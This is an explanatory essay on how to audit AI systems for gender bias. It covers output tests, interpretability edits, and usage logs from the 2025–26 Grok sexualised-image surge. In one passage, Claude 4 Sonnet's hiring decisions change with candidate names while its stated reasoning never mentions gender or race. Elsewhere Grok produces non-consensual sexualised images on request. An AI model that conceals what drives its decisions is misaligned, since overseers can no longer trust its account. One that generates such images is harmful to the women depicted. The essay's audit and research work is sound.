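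Overall, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they generally rated her as better qualified. Yet all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered her less money. The widest gap was in consulting, where Mistral offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Across all industries the gap was under three cents. An audit of only hiring or only pay would have missed a bias in the opposite direction.

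Gerszberg and colleagues also tried telling the models to be fair and unbiased, and asking them for reasons. Neither reliably reduced the differences, and asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

Their summary measure of bias is less useful than these figures. It is one minus the p-value, where the p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. With thousands of queries, even a trivial gap has a p-value near zero and so a bias score near one. The score therefore reflects how certain the researchers can be that a gap exists. An effect size such as Cohen's d shows how large the gap is.

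Open-ended writing tasks can reveal skew that comparisons between women and men would miss. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1. Each model continued stories in which an animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a shop. The researchers collected 23,800 continuations across seven animals and four settings. About 57% of the characters had no gender or a neutral one, 41% were male and 2% were female. Cats were female more often than any other animal, but still only 7% of the time.

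Whether a model looks biased depends on what one counts. About 95% of the characters with a gender were male, but the models differed widely in how often they assigned a gender. GPT-5.1 made 65% of its characters male, while Olmo 3 made 12% male and 85% neutral. An auditor who counted only male characters would rank Olmo 3 as the fairest, even though it wrote hardly any female characters.

The researchers had earlier given 1,300 people similar stories to complete. For every animal, they chose male more often than popular children's books do, so a male skew is not unique to AI. Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, suspects that companies use neutral characters to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases and have nearly erased female ones as a result. The study can't confirm this because most of the models are proprietary and, as Walsh said, "we can only poke at them from the outside".

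Image generators can have opposite gender skews. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) generated 3,200 images with two commercial models, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Each model received each of four neutral prompts 400 times, and software classified the faces. Women made up 93.7% of the people in Gemini's images and 29.4% of those in GPT's. The average of the two, 61.5%, is a mild skew toward women that matches neither model's output.

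The gender of the people GPT drew depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Men made up 99.2% of them for "a human being", 63.7% for "a person" and 27.5% for "someone". An auditor who had tried only "someone" would have concluded that GPT favours women. Gemini drew mostly women whatever the wording. About 96% of the people drawn by both models were white, so the pictures included few women of other races.

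### Prompts that testers wouldn't think of

If one word can reverse a result, a fixed list of prompts may miss a model's worst behaviour. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, built a program that looks for revealing prompts by itself. A language model writes a prompt piece by piece, under instructions not to mention gender. At each step the program tries several continuations and begins generating pictures from each. A small classifier reads the image model's internal activity and estimates how likely a picture is to show, say, a man. The program keeps the continuations with the highest scores:

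score = log P(prompt) + λ × log(average probability of a man)

P(prompt), the probability that the language model assigns to the text, keeps the prompt natural. λ sets how much weight the program gives to finding a skew.

The researchers tried this on a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had retrained to reduce bias. With an existing list of occupation prompts, 49% of the people it generated were men, so the retraining seemed to have worked. The share rose to 59% with prompts from the language model alone, and to 76% with the search. Small prompt details made a large difference in the original generator, where adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men from 65% to 95%.

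The original generator had also looked balanced on the occupation list, at 53% men. Plitsis and colleagues explain that the list mixes jobs the model associates with men and jobs it associates with women, so the skews cancelled out. A balanced total is therefore weak evidence of fairness unless the auditor also checks the results for each prompt.

Some of the search's prompts indicated the person's gender. The researchers used a language model to remove these prompts, but it missed some. Their published examples include a doctor committed to "her" patient and an engineer in a red dress and a pearl. Some of the skew towards women may therefore come from the prompts themselves.

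The classifier needs the image model's internal activity, which is a bigger problem for the case for judging models by their outputs. Outsiders can't run the search in this form on commercial generators that hide that activity. They could still test those generators with prompts found by searching open models, but a phrase that skews one generator may have no effect on another.

### What developers test and publish

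Developers can test their own systems with information that outsiders lack, such as how people use them. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) describes a paired test that compared ChatGPT's responses to requests identical except for the user's name, which served as the gender cue. The test measures what OpenAI calls "first-person fairness", meaning fairness to the person using the chatbot, as opposed to people whom an institution judges with its help. OpenAI used a language model to do much of the comparison and to look for harmful stereotypes.

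According to *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, post-training considerably reduced harmful stereotypes, and the remaining bias was greatest in open-ended tasks. When a user asked for a story, for example, the main character's gender tended to match the gender suggested by the user's name. That isn't obviously harmful, and some users may like it. The study used a language model as judge, which is a weakness because the judge may share the blind spots of the model it assesses.

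Most bias tests that companies have published are less like ordinary use. Shieh and Monroe-White reviewed ten reports in which OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic assessed their own earlier models, and found 23 tests of social bias. In 17 of them, the testers assumed a hostile user, tried to provoke biased answers or started from explicit harms such as hate speech. These tests would not show what happens when someone with no bad intentions asks for a résumé or a bedtime story.

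Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, shows how little such a report may reveal about gender. It gives results for BBQ, which covers gender along with age, race, disability and other attributes, but no separate score for gender. Mythos 5.1 answered 100% of the ambiguous questions correctly, and its bias score on them was 0.03%. Because it made almost no mistakes, it gave almost no answers that could favour a stereotype. Scores this high cannot be used to distinguish between models.

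On the questions with enough information to answer, accuracy was 89.9% and the bias score was −0.91%. Anthropic explains that the model was slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the correct answer would have confirmed a stereotype. Readers can't tell from a combined score whether this happened more with questions about women than with questions about, say, older people.

The card also covers non-consensual intimate imagery, but only together with child sexual abuse material. Anthropic tested whether the model would help build systems for producing or distributing either. A small number of responses gave some technical help under limited conditions, and Anthropic's additional safeguards made this rarer. The company published no separate rate for intimate imagery.

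### Which part of the system produced the output?

The main objection to judging models by their outputs is that what reaches the auditor may not be the model's own work. Prompt rewriting shows why this matters. Suppose a hidden layer adds the word "woman" to some requests for a picture of a chief executive, and the model always complies. The share of women in the pictures will be:

share of women = r + (1 − r) × m

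Here r is the share of requests that the layer changes, and m is the share of women that the model draws without the layer. In an invented example, the layer changes half of the requests and the model alone would draw 4% women. The result is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 52% women. The result is also 52% if the layer changes 20% of requests and the model alone would draw 40% women, or if the layer changes nothing and the model draws 52% women. The auditor sees only the total, so generating more pictures for that prompt cannot separate r from m. Without the layer, however, the model that draws 4% women would show almost every chief executive as a man.

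Refusals can also distort a comparison. When a content filter rejected a request, Gerszberg and colleagues sent it again until they got an answer, and they had to leave one healthcare résumé out of their tests of Gemini because Google's filter blocked it. This is a reasonable way to complete a dataset, but it would hide any tendency of the filter to block requests about women more often than requests about men. Balestrio cites earlier work on ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in which moderation was stricter for content specific to women than for content specific to men.

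Some systems send certain requests to a different model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from June 2026, reports that safeguards in Claude Fable 5 sent some tasks to the older Claude Opus 4.8. On a test of practical tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for those sent to Opus 4.8. The article is about ability, but an auditor of gender bias could make the same mistake of crediting or blaming one model for another's answers.

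Companies also change models without changing their names. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than those OpenAI tested at launch. Choi and colleagues recorded the dated versions of GPT and Claude they tested, which makes their test easier to repeat. Someone using a chatbot's app usually can't choose a dated version, and the company can rewrite the hidden instructions at any time, so an audit of the app may be out of date by the time it is published.

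### Users meet the whole system

Defenders of output tests can reply that people use products, not bare models. Hidden instructions can have a large effect. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, which covered long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time without the company's standard instructions and 94% of the time with them, on the claude.ai website. The samples were small, and the lower figure had a margin of error of 14 points. Still, someone in distress who uses that website gets the model with the instructions. Similarly, if a hidden instruction makes a chatbot give women and men equal advice, its users benefit, whatever the model would do without it.

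An auditor can hold the company to account without knowing which layer is at fault, since the company chose or built all of them. Testing the whole product can also catch harm from layers around the model that a test of the bare model would miss, such as a filter that refuses more requests about women. Some developers' own tests have this weakness. Anthropic ran BBQ without its standard instructions, and OpenAI ran its main safety tests of GPT-6 Astra without system-level safeguards. OpenAI's reason, that the underlying model should be safe by itself, is sensible, but those tests don't show how the finished product treats people.

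The reply works for the product that the auditor tested, but not for the many others that companies build on the same model, with their own instructions or none. Anthropic encourages those companies to add their own safeguards but can't be sure that all of them will. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends that the companies that deploy a system test it for fairness, because they are closer to its users. It adds that researchers still know little about how development decisions affect fairness later, so a good result for the bare model is a poor guide to what each product will do. It also calls on model developers to study those decisions or disclose enough for outsiders to do so. If output tests show that a company's recruitment tool underpays women, the company has enough evidence to stop using it. But to repair the tool, someone has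 to find out whether the fault is in the company's own instructions or in the model it bought.

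## The case for examining a model's internal workings

Casper and colleagues warn that a model can treat women and men alike in a test and still use gender internally, so a new kind of prompt could bring back unequal treatment. People who worry about this want auditors to have access to the model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes an input.

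In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) state most directly that output tests are necessary but may not be enough. They measured how much expertise three small models attributed to a user. To do this, they averaged a model's activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences that a beginner might write. The result, called a direction, is a pattern of activity that should grow stronger as the user seems more expert. Adding this pattern to Gemma-2-2B's activations while it screened job applicants raised its hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 25%.

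None of the three models showed a significant gender gap in scores or hiring rates in the hiring test, although the abstract lists gender among the traits that shift this internal measure. On 111 résumés for an IT job, the average score in Gemma-2-9B was 67.2 for white women and 67.3 for white men. When the models answered work questions instead, gaps appeared in particular occupations, but their direction varied. The study makes hidden gender bias plausible but provides little evidence of it.

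### Neutral descriptions, gendered guesses

Models that take images as well as text provide better evidence. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested four open-weight models on more than 800 generated pictures of workers whose gender was ambiguous. Three of the models almost never mentioned gender when asked to describe the pictures. But when asked to guess "male" or "female", all four mostly chose "male", even for jobs that women dominate. They called the hairdresser male in 88–97% of pictures and the babysitter male in 72–97%, although women hold over 90% of both jobs in the United States.

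The researchers then examined the network's activity before it produced these answers. They translated the activations for each patch of a picture into the form the model uses for words, and checked whether the nearest gendered words were male, such as "father", or female, such as "mother". For firefighters, the activity leaned male from the first layer to the last. For hairdressers, florists and preschool teachers, it leaned female in the middle layers, but this lean collapsed shortly before the answer. Someone who counted only the answers would conclude that the models associate hairdressing with men, and would miss the opposite association in the middle layers.

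To check whether this activity affects the answer, Marin-Llobet and colleagues removed a gender direction from one middle layer of one model. The share of nurses it called female fell from 65% to 30%, and the share of preschool teachers fell from 60% to 40%, while the share of firefighters stayed at zero. These figures are rough because there were only 20 pictures per occupation, but the activity clearly contributes to the answer. Removing the direction didn't make the model neutral, and a developer who tried this to get fairer guesses would have made the model call more nurses men.

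### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a method for finding where in a network a bias arises. It comes from causal mediation analysis, which Vig and colleagues applied to gender bias in language models in 2020. Other researchers later used it to find where models store facts, and *BIASEDIT* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to stereotypes.

They start with a pair of sentences such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and "Girls tend to be more determined than boys". The measure of bias is the gap between the log probabilities that the model gives the two sentences:

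gap = |log P(stereotyped sentence) − log P(other sentence)|

The model then processes the sentences in three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the researchers record the gap and every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the gendered words, here "girls" and "boys". The model can no longer read those words properly, so the gap shrinks.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but reset one activation, for one word at one layer, to its value from the clean run. The rest of the computation continues from there.

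They repeat the third step for each word and layer. In an invented example, the gap is 1.2 in the clean run and 0.3 in the corrupted one. If restoring the activation for "girls" at layer 5 raises the gap to 0.9, that state recovers 0.6 of the 0.9 that was lost, or two thirds. A state that recovers almost nothing plays little part in the bias.

Xu and colleagues averaged such traces over 500 examples in GPT2-medium, a small model from 2019. The gendered words had most of their effect in the early layers, peaking at layer 5. The effect was stronger in the parts of each layer that process words one at a time than in the parts that carry information between words.

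The researchers then trained small networks to edit the model's weights to make both sentences equally likely. The best edits were in the last few layers, even though tracing had found the strongest effect in the early ones. Editing early layers did more damage to the model's general language ability. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because later layers build on early ones, so an early change spreads and grows. The layers where tracing finds a bias entering the computation are therefore not always the best ones to edit.

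The next table gives their gender results for four models. An unbiased model would prefer the stereotyped sentence half the time. The language score is the percentage of cases in which a model prefers a sensible word to a nonsensical one, such as "fish" in the sentence about girls. The last column gives the results of repeating the test with synonyms of the stereotyped words and their alternatives.

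| Model | Prefers stereotype, before → after editing | Change in language score (points) | Same test with synonyms, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 66% → 49% | −8.8 | 53% → 53% |
| Gemma 2B | 69% → 49% | −4.8 | 52% → 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 70% → 46% | −8.8 | 48% → 58% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% → 49% | −13.4 | 45% → 49% |

Xu and colleagues describe the damage to language ability as slight, but a loss of 13 points seems more than slight. They also take the synonym results as a sign that the edits generalise, but the unedited models hardly preferred the stereotype when synonyms replaced the original words. There was therefore little bias to remove, and editing pushed Mistral further from 50%. Both the measured bias and the repair seem to depend heavily on particular words.

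### Sparse autoencoders

A trace shows where something happens but not what the activity there represents. Inspecting individual neurons rarely helps, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that separates this mixture by representing the model's activations as a combination of features from a list of thousands. Training rewards it for reconstructing the activations accurately and penalises it for using many features at once, which tends to make each feature respond to one recognisable thing, such as female first names.

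A person or a language model then reads the texts that activate each feature most strongly and writes a label for it. An auditor could use the labels to check which gender features become active while a model reads a résumé, then turn those features down and see whether the model's decision changes. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies the same approach to image generators without retraining them.

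An audit's results depend heavily on which features the auditor counts as gendered. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) uses an AI agent to search features and tells it to select only those with strong and explicit links to gender, such as pronouns, names and titles. That rule makes sense for working out a user's gender, but in a bias audit it would exclude a feature for childcare or career breaks, even though a stereotype could affect the model's output through that feature.

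Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried to predict hiring bias from a model's features before it showed in decisions. They estimated how strongly each feature pushed a model towards "yes" or "no". Models in which race and gender features ranked high seemed to become more biased in later, more realistic tests. Karvonen and Marks drew no firm conclusion because they had only a few models and many possible ways to run the analysis. The method also did not reliably predict which anti-bias instructions would stop working.

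### Removing a gender direction from hiring decisions

In their main experiment, Karvonen and Marks gave models 111 real IT résumés, changed the names and pronouns, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the four open-weight models showed almost no bias. The researchers then added details a real employer might include: Meta's name, its office locations and text about company culture from its careers page. In one model, Mistral Small 24B, the gap favouring Black over white candidates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. Gender gaps followed the same pattern, favouring women, but were generally smaller.

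Commercial models behaved similarly. Asking them for brief reasoning removed the bias, but the bias returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black candidates and women for interviews at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher than white candidates and men. For 63 résumés, its decision depended on the name and pronouns, yet its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. It accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams, treating the candidate's military IT background as transferable, but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker and counted that background against the candidate.

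Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks altered the activations of the open-weight models. They took a separate set of invented scenarios that differed only in a person's gender or race. At each layer, they averaged the activations for women and for men and subtracted one average from the other. After some rescaling, this gives a gender direction, u. Multiplying any activation v by u (the dot product, v·u) gives its position along that direction. The neutral point, b, lies halfway between the average positions for women and men. While the model reads a résumé, the program moves every activation to that point:

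v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

In an invented example, the average position is 3 for women and 1 for men, so b is 2. Activations at 2.8 and 0.9 both move to 2. They no longer differ along this direction, but the rest of each activation stays the same.

After this edit for both gender and race, the remaining gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The directions came from simple invented scenarios but also worked on real résumés, which is encouraging.

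As a side effect, the edit also raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate in the realistic setting by 13.5 points, from 53.5% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But the largest gap they report when averaging over the four instructions is 12 points, and closing it by raising the lower group would lift the acceptance rate by only six points. Closing two such gaps, for race and gender, would lift it by no more than 12 points, so the edit probably also made the model more lenient in general.

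### Gender cues that survive redaction

An employer might try something simpler, such as deleting names and pronouns before the model reads an application. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, tested how well such edits hide gender. They used 8,992 letters for applicants to a US medical training programme, 69% of them about men. They masked the names and replaced every male word with its female equivalent ("he" became "she", "father" became "mother"), then trained three language models to guess each applicant's gender.

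The classifiers were 61–63% accurate, which is worse than calling every applicant male. A fairer measure is macro F1, which scores the guesses for women and for men separately and averages the two. The classifiers scored 0.55 to 0.58, where random guessing would score about 0.5, so a faint signal remained. They scored almost 1 when the text still included pronouns. Words such as "delightful" and "humanitarian" pointed to women, and "military" and "humble" to men.

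Alexander and colleagues then masked the most telling words and retrained the classifiers. The best classifier, DistilBERT, saw its score fall only from 0.58 to 0.55. Llama 2's score fell much further, to 0.41, which is what a classifier would score by answering "male" every time. Llama 2 had probably stopped distinguishing between the letters, so the drop doesn't show that the masking worked.

The classifiers were trained to find gender, and the researchers had no data on who got a place. The study therefore shows that a model could infer gender from a redacted letter, not that a hiring model would do so or act on it. Changing only names and pronouns wouldn't show whether it would, because the remaining cues would be the same in both versions. An auditor with white-box access could neutralise the gender direction and see whether decisions on redacted applications changed. Karvonen and Marks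 did something similar for race. Models favoured anonymous candidates who listed a historically Black college, and neutralising a race direction found from explicit cues reduced that bias too.

### Whether auditors need the weights

The experiments with the clearest results also undermine part of the case for white-box access. Karvonen and Marks discovered the hiring bias by using more realistic prompts, which anyone can write, and their attempt to predict it from the model's internals was inconclusive. Asking the vision models to guess was enough to expose their preference for "male". In both cases, better output tests revealed the problem, and access to the internals helped to explain or reduce it.

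Some explanations don't need the weights either. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, describe a way to find which visible concepts influence an image model. To test whether a classifier relies on smiling when it labels people male, their program uses a separate vision-language model to find 50 pictures of smiling people and locate the mouth in each. It hides that region by, for example, blurring it. The drop in the classifier's probability of "male" measures how much the smile mattered:

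influence = P(male | original picture) − P(male | picture with the smile hidden)

The program averages each concept's effect over the pictures and lowers the score of concepts whose effect varies widely between pictures. Tokas and colleagues also applied the method to several leading image-captioning models. A tie or a toaster in the picture led to captions about men, and a cake or a hair dryer to captions about women. An auditor could use these findings to choose which objects to vary in further tests.

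The researchers compared Hide and Seek with TCAV, an older technique that, unlike theirs, needs access to a model's internals. On photographs of faces, TCAV's rankings of concepts had a correlation of only 0.19 to 0.32 with a reference ranking, and Hide and Seek did better. The comparison may favor Hide and Seek, because the researchers also built the reference by hiding parts of pictures. They acknowledge the similarity and ran another experiment to check whether it affected the results. Still, TCAV's low scores are a reminder that access to a model's weights doesn't guarantee a good explanation.

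Hide and Seek works only on vision models, and for classifiers it needs probabilities, which many commercial products don't reveal. The model it uses to find concepts can also be biased. Tokas and colleagues note that such models may represent "baldness" and "male" similarly, so they add a step to separate the two. Most importantly, although the method explains which part of an input changed the output, it can't show whether a signal inside the network disappeared before the answer, as the female signal did for hairdressers. It also can't remove such a signal.

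### What a located signal leaves unexplained

All the models in these white-box experiments were small by current standards, with at most 27 billion weights. The findings may not carry over to the largest commercial models, and some didn't carry over between small ones. Setting the gender and race directions to zero, a cruder edit than moving activations to a midpoint, worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. In Fuentes and Mueller's hiring test, the Gemma models gave higher expertise scores to the candidates they accepted, but Llama-3-8B often gave higher scores to those it rejected.

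Removing a direction can also leave gender information behind. Marin-Llobet and colleagues expected their edit to have only a partial effect, because the information is spread over many directions, layers and parts of the picture. They also point to earlier research on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a model, which found that attempts to remove gender bias mostly hid it. Even a guarantee that no linear classifier can recover gender doesn't cover more complex classifiers, such as neural networks. An auditor who confirms that one direction is gone therefore can't certify that the model has no other way to use gender.

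Finding a signal doesn't identify the training examples that produced it either. Marin-Llobet and colleagues partly traced the late loss of the female signal by examining a version of one model from before post-training. The loss was already there in a milder form, so post-training had strengthened it but not created it. They also found that changing a construction worker's hat to pink roughly halved the male signal. They suspect that the model learned this from pictures in which pink appears alongside women, but they didn't search the training data for them. They also couldn't explain why the models default to "male". They think a simple excess of men in the data is an unlikely cause, because the same default appears in occupations where the data probably show plenty of women. Linking a signal to particular examples is the task of training data attribution, which requires the data as well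 as the weights.

Finding the feature relevant to non-consensual intimate imagery might reveal very little, because any generator that can draw people must represent women's faces and bodies, whether its users make family portraits or fake nudes.

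## The case for tracing harm through how models are used

People who want to trace harm through use argue that the most serious gendered harms, especially non-consensual intimate imagery and harassment, come from what people do with a system. Training data and weights reveal little about how people use it, so auditors most need records of use.

Usage logs show what people asked for and what they received. Safeguard settings show which requests a company's filters should block, and when someone tightened or loosened them. Abuse reports show who complained and how long the company took to act. Outsiders normally have none of these, and without them even a clear change in visible abuse is hard to interpret:

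abusive images = abusive requests × (1 − share blocked)

In an invented example, users make 100,000 abusive requests in a week and filters block 10%, which leaves 90,000 images. A month later, the weekly total is 9,000 images. The filters may now block 91% of requests, or they may still block 10% while users have lost interest and make only 10,000 requests. The company can tell which happened because it sees the requests, but someone who counts only the images can't.

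Harassment by text is even harder to see from outside. In a UNESCO report, *Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence in an Era of Generative AI*, Chowdhury (2023) warned that generative AI would bring more attackers, automated campaigns and messages written convincingly in many different voices. It could also produce "synthetic histories", which are realistic but false accounts of a person's past. A single harassing message may look like ordinary criticism. A tester who reads outputs one at a time would miss the abuse, which lies in how many messages someone sends and to whom.

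Chowdhury noted in 2023 that no global statistics on such violence existed for the era of generative AI. The closest figure was a 2020 estimate that 58% of young women had faced harassment on social media.

### The Grok images

In the winter of 2025–26, outsiders got something close to a usage log because the chatbot Grok published its outputs. Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X. Anyone who mentions Grok's account in a post on X can ask it a question or have it alter a picture, and its reply is public.

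On 29 December, Grok gained a feature for altering photos of real people, according to The Independent. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, for The New York Times, that interest surged two days later, when Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users flooded Grok's account with requests to undress women, and sometimes children, in real photographs. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

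X restricted image creation to paying users on 8 or 9 January (reports differ). On 14 January it added limits on depicting real people in revealing clothing. The obvious explanations are a new feature and a famous promoter for the rise, and the new restrictions for the fall. None of these involves the training data, so an audit of Grok's data in early December could not have predicted the scale of what followed.

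### How outside groups counted

Three groups estimated how much of this material was sexual. Each used AI models to label the images.

| Who counted | Images examined | Period | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| The New York Times | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
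| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | 20,000, drawn at random | 29 December to 8 or 9 January | Sexualised images of women, men or children | 65% |

The first count came from *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the non-profit AI Forensics. Bouchaud collected images that Grok had made for 8,500 users, without selecting for content, and used Google's Gemini model to record the apparent gender, age and clothing of anyone shown. Of the images with people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, 81% showed women, and these images of women made up about 43% of the whole sample. Bouchaud also checked 100 images by hand and found the same proportions, but a check that small has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points.

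At the Times, one model identified images of women, another classified them as sexual or not, and reporters then reviewed a selection. Applying the 41% to all 4.4 million images gives 1.8 million sexualised images of women, which Conger and colleagues call a conservative estimate.

CCDH, which researches online hate, found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample, according to the table that The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces. Scaled up to the 4.6 million images that Grok made in the period, that is about three million. The standard formula shows how far chance alone could have shifted the result:

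margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share found in the sample and n is the number of images sampled. With p at 0.65 and n at 20,000, the margin is about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images, either way. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on only 101 images. Scaling these up gives about 23,000 images, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Definitions explain far more of the difference between these estimates than chance does. CCDH counted people in swimwear as sexualised, so an ordinary beach picture could qualify. It also included men, and if 81% of its sexualised images showed women, as in Bouchaud's sample, its figure for women alone would be about 53%. That is still well above the Times's 41%, probably because the Times labelled images more strictly.

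Labelling errors don't shrink as a sample grows, so it matters who did the labelling. The Decoder's table describes CCDH's analysis as AI-assisted, while a CCDH spokesperson says in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* that the sample was "manually reviewed". Both could be true if a model assigned the labels and people checked them.

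Estimates of harm can vary greatly depending on what is counted. The detection company Copyleaks estimated about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute for a single day early in the surge, 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. It counted only the images in the stream it observed that seemed non-consensual. CCDH's total works out at 190 sexualised images a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

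The larger counts don't measure consent, because a picture doesn't show whether its subject agreed to it. Musk's bikini picture of himself, for example, would count as sexualised. Bouchaud's separate sample of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok offers indirect evidence. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those, the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. People therefore mostly used Grok under other people's posts, but the figures include people who were only asking questions, so they don't show how many users altered a stranger's photo.

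Only 30% of the users who asked for images showed a face in their profile picture, and 83% of those users looked male. Public figures appeared in 6% of the images, so most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. In *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience examined 1,625 abusive requests. Women were the subject of 72%, and 98% of those requests were sexualised. Because the sample contained only abusive requests, it can't show how common abuse was, but it does show whom the abusers targeted. No test of how Grok portrays women by default would have revealed who made these requests or whom they targeted.

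### What nobody could count

All these counts relied on Grok posting its images in public. Conger and colleagues found that people could still generate sexual content in private on Grok's own app and website, which X's restrictions in January did not cover.

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. The app and website could still produce far more explicit images than X. The fall is good evidence that abuse declined on the public account, but some users may have moved to the app. Outsiders could show that private abuse was possible and find individual cases, but they couldn't estimate even roughly how many images it involved, because only xAI had the records.

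Even the public record was incomplete and short-lived. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X, so a researcher who started that day would have missed most of them. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that the company also blocked research by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch into AI-generated sexual images, a problem that extended well beyond Grok. In 2023 Musk sued CCDH over an earlier collection of X data. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending when the Grok estimates appeared.

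### What regulators demanded and found

Regulators can compel companies to disclose information that researchers have to guess. On 12 January, Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, opened an investigation into whether X had assessed the risk of illegal images spreading on its service and acted to prevent their spread. Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information, which the company must answer accurately and on time or face fines (Ofcom, 2026). In February, according to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom announced its own audit of X and of Grok on X, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controls.

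By October, Ofcom had found one fault, which under certain conditions let accounts that had not proved their owner's age reach pornography on X. The company fixed it, and Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that it was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom then narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate image abuse. As of 14 October, it had issued no provisional decision and planned another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The case page gives no figures for abusive requests, refusals or complaints.

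That month, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Grok was still generating sexualised images even when users said the subject had not consented. The article doesn't make clear who ran those tests, and Ofcom's case page contains no such finding. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated material still on the Grok platform.

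British online safety law has a gap similar to the one in the public counts. It generally covers images that a chatbot makes without searching the internet only if users can share them with one another through the service, or if they are pornographic, in which case the provider must check users' ages. Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, may be able to go further. On 3 February it opened an investigation into X and xAI that covers how they developed and deployed Grok.

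The European Commission opened its own case against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. X had already been fined €120 million for breaching the act's transparency rules, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. The Commission's case stops national regulators from enforcing the act against the same suspected breaches, so a slow investigation delays enforcement across the EU.

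It was still unresolved on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) criticised X's risk assessments in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. X has published three annual reports, none of which assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The public is supposed to learn from these reports how people might misuse the service, but X decided for itself which parts to include.

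### From a base model to a nudify app

One group of companies had the logs, settings and complaints for Grok, but for much of the abuse people commit with other tools, no single company has all three.

Deepfake abuse often starts when someone alters an open-weight image generator. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, used public descriptions and download counts on two model-sharing sites, Hugging Face and Civitai, to identify almost 35,000 variants made to depict particular real people. Most were on Civitai. Many were small add-on files that adjust a base model, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, to reproduce one person's likeness. About 96% of the variants targeted women, from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and many of the descriptions signalled an intention to make intimate images.

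People had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since November 2022. This is the last figure available before the variants move to private computers and apps, where their use can't be traced. It doesn't measure the number of victims or images, because one download may lead to thousands of pictures or to none, and not every variant served a sexual purpose.

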